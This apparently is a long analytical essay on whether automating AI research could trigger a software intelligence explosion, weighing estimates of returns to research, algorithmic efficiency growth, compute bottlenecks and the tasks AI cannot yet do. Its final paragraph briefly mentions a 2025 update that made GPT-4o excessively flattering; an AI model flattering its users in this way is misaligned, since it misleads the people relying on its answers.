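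Progress can slow even while the AI workforce grows, so people who expect an explosion are mistaken if they treat a growing workforce as enough. In the row for r = 0.8, the workforce doubles every time A does. After ten doublings, there are about a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they make progress at about a third of the original pace.

The fields that Bloom and colleagues studied fall on both sides of the threshold. For chips, β is 0.2, so r is about 5. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a factor of more than two million, and sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, it would have far exceeded that 18-fold increase, and progress would have accelerated. For corn, r is somewhere between 0.14 and 0.22, so a workforce that grew only as fast as yields would have been far too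 small to keep yields growing at the same pace.

These values of r barely depend on how much duplication there is. Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ at 0.75 instead of 1, and the yearly fall in research productivity for chips shrank from 6.8% to 5.1%. That lowers β by a quarter, the same proportion as λ, so r stays at about 5. This makes r easier to estimate for AI, since λ is very hard to observe on its own.

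Something like this has happened before, on a much slower timescale. Forethought points to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only about 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land and come up with better ways to farm it, which fed still more people. Each doubling was faster than the last, even though people were using up the easy inventions. The acceleration has since stopped, despite plenty of ideas being left to find. This is largely because people in richer societies have fewer children, so more output no longer leads to more people.

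### Objections to the measure

*Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation*, an essay on the working paper, accepts that research productivity may well be falling but considers the attempt to measure the fall crude. One reason is that nobody can count ideas. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an idea as whatever raises A by a fixed percentage, so the growth rate of A serves as the count of ideas. For the whole economy, they use the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital can't explain. This measure also includes changes that have little to do with research, such as workers moving to better-run firms, and it probably misses much of the value of software.

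Those flaws are real, but they would have to be enormous to reverse the result. Research effort is 23 times what it was in the 1930s, so if research productivity had stayed constant, productivity would be growing 23 times as fast as it did then. The statistics may measure free software badly, but they don't omit that much growth. For chips, the choice of measure also matters less than one might expect. When the economists replaced transistor density with the productivity of the whole semiconductor industry in their robustness checks, β was 0.3 instead of 0.2.

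The average graduate may also become less able as more people go to university. If so, dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage overstates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues tested this by assuming that the wage of an equally able graduate grew by an extra 1% a year. Research productivity in the US economy still fell by 4.1% a year, and β dropped from 3.4 to 2.5. That is a large change in the estimate, but it still implies that ideas get harder to find. Counting researchers in other rich countries, whose discoveries Americans also use, made the fall about as large or larger.

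Established firms may have moved towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving anything. Bloom and colleagues accept this as a possible alternative explanation for the fall in research productivity. If it is right, ideas are easier to find than their figures suggest, and some of the measured β reflects wasted effort. But even if there was no defensive research in the 1930s, it would have to make up around 98% of research today to explain the whole 41-fold fall, so it seems more likely to explain part of it.

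The most interesting objection is to the baseline assumption that a fixed number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post from a US think tank, makes this point about Moore's Law. The latest doubling of chip density adds millions of times as many transistors as a doubling did in the early 1970s, so it seems odd to complain that it takes 18 times as many people. Each researcher achieves far more than before in absolute terms. A review for the OECD also notes that many people who study innovation don't adopt Bloom and colleagues' framing.

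The economists largely concede this. They write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Both descriptions fit the Jones model, because a β of 0.2 means that absolute gains get easier while percentage gains get harder. But the result doesn't always depend on the baseline. For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues used a baseline of a constant number of approvals a year, not a constant percentage increase, and research productivity still fell fivefold.

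Percentage growth is the right measure for AI, since the dispute is over whether the percentage pace will rise. But the objection exposes a weakness in comparing β across fields. If someone measured chips by the square of their density, the growth rate would double and β would halve, even though the research would be just as hard. Part of the gap between 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy may therefore come from the choice of measure. The threshold for automated research avoids this problem if it includes Tadepalli's η, because changing the measure alters β and η by the same factor, so λη/β stays the same. Estimating that ratio requires data on how quickly AI systems become more efficient as research effort grows, which records of corn yields and transistor counts can't provide.

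## How fast do returns to research diminish in AI software?

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research (r) in AI software by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) by the growth rate of research effort (R). This estimate is exact only when A grows at a constant rate.

Suppose A and research effort both triple every year. Because both compound, r is the ratio of the logarithms of their annual growth factors, ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Each doubling of effort then doubles A once, which is the threshold for acceleration. If A grew tenfold a year with the same growth in effort, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. It is quicker to divide the doubling time of effort by the doubling time of A. If effort doubles every 13 months and A every 9, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

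Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that both quantities triple in AI, so r = 1 is a plausible value as well as a convenient example. But neither growth rate is well established.

### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody can observe A directly. Researchers usually estimate how much models should have improved from the growth in training compute alone, then attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their estimate of A therefore includes everything that compute doesn't explain, such as better training data, along with any error in the compute figures.

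The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an Epoch AI study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year, so A roughly tripled each year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the underlying doubling time at about 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to growth of 1.8x to 5.3x a year.

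Those data stop in 2023 and leave out post-training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found slower progress in pretraining, at 1.5x a year for models trained with little compute and 2.5x at frontier scale. Most of the other estimates published since are higher. Cunningham and colleagues list two that cover the whole training process. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put the rate at 3.5x a year, and in February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI put it at 10x.

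Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide another estimate: each year, models need about 6x less compute to reach the same capability. The range around this estimate is very wide, and they consider it broadly consistent with earlier work. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. This puts models that never took the same test on a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

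The highest figures, 16x to 60x, come from a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They measure catch-up progress, the rate at which developers need less compute to match a level of performance that a leading model has already reached.

| What the estimate covers | Published | Growth in A per year | r if effort triples each year |
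|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2024 | 3x (1.8x to 5.3x) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Pretraining, at small and frontier scale | 2025 | 1.5x and 2.5x | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Whole training process | 2025 | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| Capability across many benchmarks | December 2025 | about 6x | 1.6 |
| Whole training process | February 2026 | 10x | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models | December 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2.5 to 3.7 |

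Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual post-training techniques were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally a hundredfold one, though only in particular domains. Most of these gains are missing from measures based on predicting text. Benchmarks do capture them, but the result depends on which benchmarks are chosen. In the data that Ho and colleagues compiled, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would predict, and worse on one that involves images. If a company concentrates on coding, its A will seem to grow faster when measured with coding benchmarks than with others.

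Catch-up progress is closest to the literal definition of A, since it holds capability fixed. But a company that is catching up knows that the goal is achievable, and it can train its model on the answers of stronger models. Neither advantage helps the leading company go further, so the catch-up figures probably overstate r at the frontier.

Newer data aren't necessarily better, either. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024. If a company used more compute than outsiders assume, they will mistake the effect of the extra compute for better algorithms. A range of 3x to 10x seems fair for the whole training process at the frontier. This gives an r of 1 to 2.1 if research effort triples.

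Progress may also have been less steady than a yearly average suggests. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and training data. If two discoveries account for most of a decade's progress, the average growth rate may not be a good guide to how much progress the next increase in research effort will bring.

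### How fast research effort grows

How fast research effort grows depends on how quickly companies add people and compute, and on how they divide spending between the two. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model.

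If people have a weight of one-third in research effort and compute has two-thirds, effort grows about 2.8-fold a year when staff double and compute grows 3.3-fold. If A triples each year, r is 1.07. If staff triple instead of doubling, effort grows 3.2-fold and r is 0.95. So even if A is known to triple each year, uncertainty about headcount alone is enough to move r across the threshold of 1.

Counting only people makes a bigger difference. When staff double and A triples, the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.58, compared with 1.07 when compute is included. Compute has been growing faster than the workforce, so leaving it out credits researchers with discoveries that also depended on more chips.

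Estimates of r could also be too low if they count only staff at the leading AI companies. These companies use ideas from universities and from one another, and the wider research community has probably grown more slowly than their staff, so counting only their staff overstates the growth in research effort. Total headcount also includes sales and support staff, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the number of researchers has grown at the same rate.

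There are no public figures for what companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. This input was probably small until coding agents became useful, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour accounted for 5% of research spending and everything else grew at the usual 3x a year, research effort would have grown about 2.1-fold in those six months, compared with 1.7-fold if AI labour is left out. If A kept growing at its old pace, the measured r for that period would be 0.73. This calculation is crude because the spending share would change a great deal during such rapid growth, but leaving out AI labour could make r look too high from now on.

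Cunningham and colleagues assume for now that the spending share is low, and set the growth of effort at 3x. They acknowledge that effort is probably growing much faster now, and defend the assumption partly by noting that their figure for A dates from 2024. But that figure covers growth from 2012 to 2023, while the growth in staff and chips comes mostly from later years. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, r for that period was above 1.

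They also suggest measuring effort by total research spending, adjusted for inflation. This would avoid having to add up people and chips, but the adjustment requires a price index, and no existing one fits a budget in which computing gets rapidly cheaper but wages don't fall.

### Estimates from other software

Before anyone had good data on AI companies, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for several kinds of software whose progress other researchers had already measured. The table shows four of them. Computer vision software recognizes images. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, and a system is more efficient here if it needs less practice. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under fixed constraints.

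| | Efficiency doubles every | Simple ratio of growth rates | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

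All four medians are above 1, but only for SAT solvers is the whole interval above 1, and they also have the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's Law with a claim in one paper's abstract that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware. The computer vision figures are the most relevant to language models, and they imply a 75% to 95% probability that r exceeds 1, if the model behind them is right.

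In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to three subfields of AI, with language models replacing the two older kinds of software. Chan and colleagues rely on this work for their claim that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty, and note that the finding depends on limited data and a simplified model.

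### One data point at a time

For each of the four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one number for progress, the average growth rate over the whole period. The Jones model has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant for overall speed), and fitting it requires at least four observations of A. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a broad assumption about r, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the average growth rate to narrow it.

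The interval for computer vision is much narrower than that, but only partly because of the data. Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that make steady growth in both effort and efficiency the typical case, and the simple ratio is correct when growth is steady. It is therefore not surprising that the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are so close to the simple ratios. The intervals also assume that the Jones model is right, which a single data point can't test. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge all this but still prefer the method to the simple ratio because it gives at least some idea of the uncertainty.

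A longer record can change the estimate a great deal. One study of the open-source chess program Stockfish used 255 data points on efficiency between 2013 and 2024. It converted gains in playing strength into computing power, counting 100 Elo points as about a doubling, and measured research effort by the daily number of tests on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, a simple ratio of 2.4. The full record gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is about a third of the simple ratio, though too imprecise to rule out an r of 1.

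The gap arose because Stockfish was not on a steady growth path. With an r of 0.83, increasing tests by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency grew much faster than that on average, partly because of a jump in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Using the simple ratio means assuming that research effort could sustain all of this growth indefinitely.

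If the simple ratio were wrong by the same factor in computer vision, r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.45. There is no particular reason to think the error is that large, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the steady path a reasonable approximation for AI because past progress looks smooth. But deep learning transformed computer vision at the start of the period studied, so researchers may well have been working through a backlog of easy ideas, a possibility that an average growth rate can't rule out.

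### Does the count of researchers measure research?

Any two quantities that grow steadily have a ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Erdil and colleagues found this problem even in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy. The number of researchers and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If λ is well above zero, the estimate of r for the economy, around 0.25, is fairly robust.

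Stockfish did better on this check too. The number of Stockfish tests varied enough to show a statistically significant link with progress, but causation could run partly the other way, since developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas.

An estimate of r can be wrong if it is based on the wrong set of researchers. For the four fields in the table, Erdil and colleagues counted everyone who had published a paper on the subject in a large database. In computer vision, they counted only papers that also involved deep learning, and their figures imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. A broader count would have started from a larger base and grown more slowly, which would have raised r.

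Counting authors also gives a student's first paper the same weight as a leading researcher's work, and it leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Modern language models, for instance, depend on residual connections, which came from computer vision. A growing field may also attract less able people, in which case real effort grew more slowly than the count, and r is higher than the estimate. Leaving out compute, which grew quickly, has the opposite effect. These errors don't obviously cancel out, and Erdil and colleagues had too little data to find out which count fits best. They say that if they chose badly, the results are still useful as a demonstration of the method.

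### Forethought's range of 1 to 4

Forethought gathered these estimates and concluded that r for AI software is probably between 1 and 4, higher than most of the individual figures. It started from 1.4 for computer vision and a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that suggested a value at least as high for language models. It then adjusted upward for two reasons. Post-training techniques and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might up to double r. New capabilities that don't appear as efficiency gains might double it again.

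Both adjustments are judgements, but later estimates of A allow a partial check of the first. Raising A from 3x for pretraining to 3.5x for the whole training process, the 2025 estimate, increases r by only 14%. Raising it to 10x, the February 2026 estimate, would slightly more than double r. Forethought's upper figure for the first adjustment is therefore about right if the 2026 estimate is correct, and much too high if the 2025 one is. The second adjustment is harder to check, and the two may overlap, because estimates based on benchmark scores already include many new capabilities.

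Forethought also calculated an r of about 4 for algorithms in general. A survey of many kinds of algorithm found a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Forethought treats this result with great caution. Most programmers never work on improving basic algorithms, so their numbers are a poor measure of the effort behind those improvements.

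### From past returns to an automated laboratory

All of these estimates come from a period when people did the research and had more compute every year. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would differ in both respects, and Forethought accepts that its range of 1 to 4 doesn't apply directly to such a laboratory.

Fixed compute could keep progress from accelerating. Suppose again that people account for a third of research effort and compute for two-thirds. If AI researchers replace the people and their number doubles, while the amount of experimentation stays the same, effort rises by only 26% (2 to the power of 1/3 is about 1.26). Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 3, instead of above 1, and the central values of 1.2 to 1.9 are well below that.

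Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to A, so does research effort, and the threshold returns to 1. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop them once the answer is clear, or concentrate on techniques that need little compute, such as better prompts.

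This reply is sound if experiments can shrink as algorithms improve. But if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, and companies use each efficiency gain to train something more capable, a given stock of chips won't support many more useful experiments. Forethought also concedes that returns might diminish faster with fixed hardware, because each past increase in compute let researchers look for algorithms at a scale nobody had tried, where some easy discoveries remained. For these reasons, it cuts its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. The cut is another judgement, and the new range runs from about half the threshold to about twice it.

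Even if r is above 1 when automation arrives, it will fall as AI software nears its physical limits. Forethought argues that the first AI systems that can do all the research are unlikely to be close to those limits. These systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses in growing to adulthood, which suggests that more efficient ways of learning are possible. Forethought also expects r to be higher if automation comes soon, because researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements.

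The comparison with the brain is good evidence that large improvements exist, but r depends on how much work it takes to find them. Research could become much harder long before it reaches a physical limit, as it has in most of the fields Bloom and colleagues studied.

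## Can a shortage of compute or of human work stop the loop?

Estimates of the returns to research (r) treat research effort as a single quantity. But if a laboratory automated its research on a fixed stock of chips, AI systems would supply far more thinking, while the compute for experiments stayed the same and people still did whatever the AI systems couldn't. Whether progress accelerated would then depend on how well the extra thinking could replace compute and human work.

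### Substitutes and complements

Suppose research effort (R) combines experiments (E) and thinking (L) as follows:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of experiments limits R. If σ is exactly 1, R is the geometric mean of the two inputs.

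The table starts with one unit of each input and shows R when only the thinking grows.

| σ | 10x the thinking | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that adds a million equally good AI researchers has about 1,000 times as much thinking. If σ is 0.5, its research effort only doubles, and further AI researchers add almost nothing. If σ is 0.8, effort can grow up to 16-fold, which leaves room for a large growth spurt before progress stalls. The ceiling therefore depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other.

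In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put a function of this kind into the Jones model and worked out when automated research would accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and r has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the share of thinking in research effort, so the threshold is again 3 if that share is a third. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits its ceiling, and acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as algorithmic efficiency (A) rises. They consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to produce an explosion.

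### Two answers from the same laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute got cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace human work with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will not. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental rates.

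Counting all research compute as the input gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between compute and thinking. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company buys about six times as much compute per employee. Thinking and compute are then strong substitutes, so AI progress could explode even with a fixed supply of chips.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its frontier models, and estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

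The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the relevant price is that of computing, this suggests they replaced labour with compute as compute got cheaper. But frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so experiments near that size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on an input as it gets more expensive probably can't replace it with labour.

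The data can't show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of this. The first estimate has better data behind it, but controlling for the size of training runs lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, and σ should have stayed the same if raw compute were the right input.

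### Must experiments grow with the models?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These figures make the assumed ratio of one to three look far too low, though this would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant.

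The 90% figure also means that a company short of experiment compute can't get much more by cancelling its final training runs, since stopping all of them would give everything else only 11% more compute. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so unless each one comes to need less compute, using more of them leaves less for testing their ideas.

But the figure doesn't show how large the experiments were, which matters more than their share of the budget. The compute for one frontier-scale experiment could run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size. If the small experiments are informative enough, AI researchers have plenty of compute.

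Whitfill and Wu multiply the number of experiments by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small ones. A fixed factor doesn't change their conclusion, because even if a laboratory had a thousand times as many useful experiments, the number would stay constant while the AI workforce grew. More efficient algorithms don't help in this version either, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model by the same proportion. To escape the limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

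Chan and colleagues think small experiments might substitute for large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and more research could plausibly improve the methods. This argument is good when a company wants to predict how a known recipe will behave with more compute, but weaker when it has to choose between unfamiliar designs, because the best design at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and accept that the limited data point against an explosion if experiments have to grow with frontier training runs.

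### Algorithms that pay off at scale

The largest algorithmic gains of the past decade depended on scale, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and his co-authors trained small language models using the transformer and the older LSTM design, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute used for leading models in 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

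Most of the smaller improvements tested gave about the same gain at every scale, usually less than a factor of two. These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the measured effects of the individual changes, including the switch to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement at small scale, but together the changes delivered only 7.9-fold. The combined gain from many small speedups may therefore be much less than their product.

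The study accounts for a total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured at the 2023 level of compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which became more valuable as compute grew. For very small models, the efficiency gain over the same period might have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

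The measured pace of progress can therefore depend on what a new model is compared with. Suppose a company trains a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network is active at a time. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because each model is larger than the last, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold, which would be measured as no progress. The company discovers nothing new, whichever comparison is used. Some of the past growth in A may have been growth in compute, which would make historical estimates of r too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

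The study's evidence that gains depend on scale is persuasive, but its exact multipliers are much less certain. Its biggest model had only 29 million parameters, and its estimates for 2023 extrapolate the trend across about six orders of magnitude of compute. A better-tuned LSTM might have closed some of the gap. The study also leaves out recent methods such as reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how this could stop the loop. The usual assumption is that capability (C) is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute (T). They consider what would happen if, instead,

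C = min(A, T) · T

The smaller of A and T limits how much the algorithms can contribute. The numbers in the table are arbitrary units.

| T | A | C if C = A · T | C if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100. Raising A another tenfold has no effect, so the AI researchers stop improving and the loop stops. If the company later acquires ten times as many chips, capability rises a hundredfold, because it then has enough compute to use the better algorithms.

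But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies kept buying more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that only worked at even larger scales, and no way to test them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the supply of chips stopped growing, research could turn to making better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This makes a permanent stall less likely, but it's hard to say how fast progress would be, because no leading company has had to work that way for long.

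### Can AI make its own data?

Many improvements counted as better algorithms are better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He was referring both to filtering text for pretraining and to the tasks and examples that companies create for post-training. His claim is consistent with the scaling experiments, which kept the data the same and left part of the estimated historical gain unexplained.

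If Millidge is right, the loop depends on whether AI systems can produce better data. Filtering probably gives a one-time boost, since a company can remove bad text only once. Post-training data are more promising, because AI systems can help design new tasks and generate attempts at them. But Epoch AI's 2024 study of pretraining found that most algorithmic progress makes a given amount of data go further. If so, a fixed supply of text would constrain progress less.

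Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. This is partly true of AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology often needs slower and noisier tests in the physical world, so progress there could lag even if AI research accelerated.

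In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is less confident that AI systems can do the data work. For example, the team behind Tülu 3, a set of open models he worked on, found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that a system could not have reached by steadily raising one score.

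### The tasks AI can't do

Lambert considers this typical of AI research. He describes people looking through data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch. AI systems are better suited to rapid trial and error against a narrow measure, which can improve a model but wouldn't have given anyone the idea of training GPT-3. He expected AI to make research easier and faster, but he thought growing complexity and more expensive compute would prevent an explosion.

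Some of his essay has dated, such as his view that companies were unlikely to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of compute. Chan and colleagues now cite Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of its research and development work on their own in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only at a high level. Most of the work was still outside that category, and the remaining tasks could limit the pace even if only a few were left.

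Tadepalli models this limit by dividing AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency, how much they produce on those tasks per unit of compute. Getting better at a task they can already do therefore raises their efficiency, not their capability. In the model, the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI systems are fixed. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can only partly make up for too little on another.

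Suppose efficiency improves without limit, but the share of tasks AI can do stays the same. People move to the tasks that only they can do, and research effort approaches

(human researchers) × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well one task can replace another. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
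|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 6x |
| 90% | 10x | about 370x |
| 99% | 100x | about 130,000x |

At σ = 0, every task is indispensable and the result matches Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from Epoch AI's economic model, not from measurements of AI research. At that value, progress can speed up enormously before the last few human tasks stop it, but they do stop it unless AI systems keep taking over more of them.

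If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the size of the AI workforce limits research effort. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough compute for the equivalent of 9,000 AI researchers has at most ten times its original research effort. Teaching the AI systems new tasks spreads them across more of the work but doesn't increase their number. Progress slows because the workforce is fixed and ideas get harder to find.

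Acceleration therefore requires both limits to rise fast enough, and Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI systems do per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon for frontier models, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With software progress alone, the share of work that only people can do shrinks by about 69% a year. At σ = 0.61, this raises the human ceiling on research about 20-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold growth in research staff.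 The resulting return is 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for his inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return was too low in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for very noisy data. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency had the lower return, which suggests that the cost of running AI researchers is a tighter limit than the range of tasks they can do.

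That conclusion depends heavily on how well METR's tasks represent research. Tadepalli estimates the spread of long research tasks from only 15 tasks, those longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour would cut the capability return to about 1.4, as would setting σ to 0. Making both changes would cut it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike the messy work Lambert describes. If AI systems struggle more with judgement than with task length, they won't automate the remaining work as quickly as Tadepalli assumes when their time horizons grow.

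The efficiency return is just as sensitive to modelling choices. Half its weight comes from the falling price of open models at a fixed score on a science test, and the rest from three estimates of training efficiency. One of these estimates covers only the small part of past progress that didn't depend on scale, and leaving it out would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.3. But the model also omits experiment compute. When Tadepalli counts it as part of research effort in a separate calculation, effort grows about 3.2-fold a year, which would reduce the return to 0.8. The 49% figure is therefore weak evidence on whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop.

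Chan and colleagues cite a model in which AI automates both software and hardware research. In that model, automation can in principle trigger an explosion despite tasks that AI can't do, if automation advances quickly enough. But they know of no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

### Waiting for training runs

Even with enough chips and no human tasks left, a laboratory may have to wait for its models to train. If each generation needs a three-month run, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers produce ideas. This doesn't put a fixed limit on the pace of progress, because each generation could be a larger improvement. To fit three years of progress at 3x a year into six months, two successive runs would each have to raise A 5.2-fold.

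Companies can also improve an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest doing this repeatedly, so that improved AI systems can start doing research without waiting for a full training run. Lambert's experience suggests that post-training is harder to automate than it sounds. Developers often train and merge many intermediate versions to add new abilities without damaging old ones, and this can go wrong, as it did in 2025 when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Lambert also doubted that reinforcement learning would teach models skills far outside those covered in pretraining.

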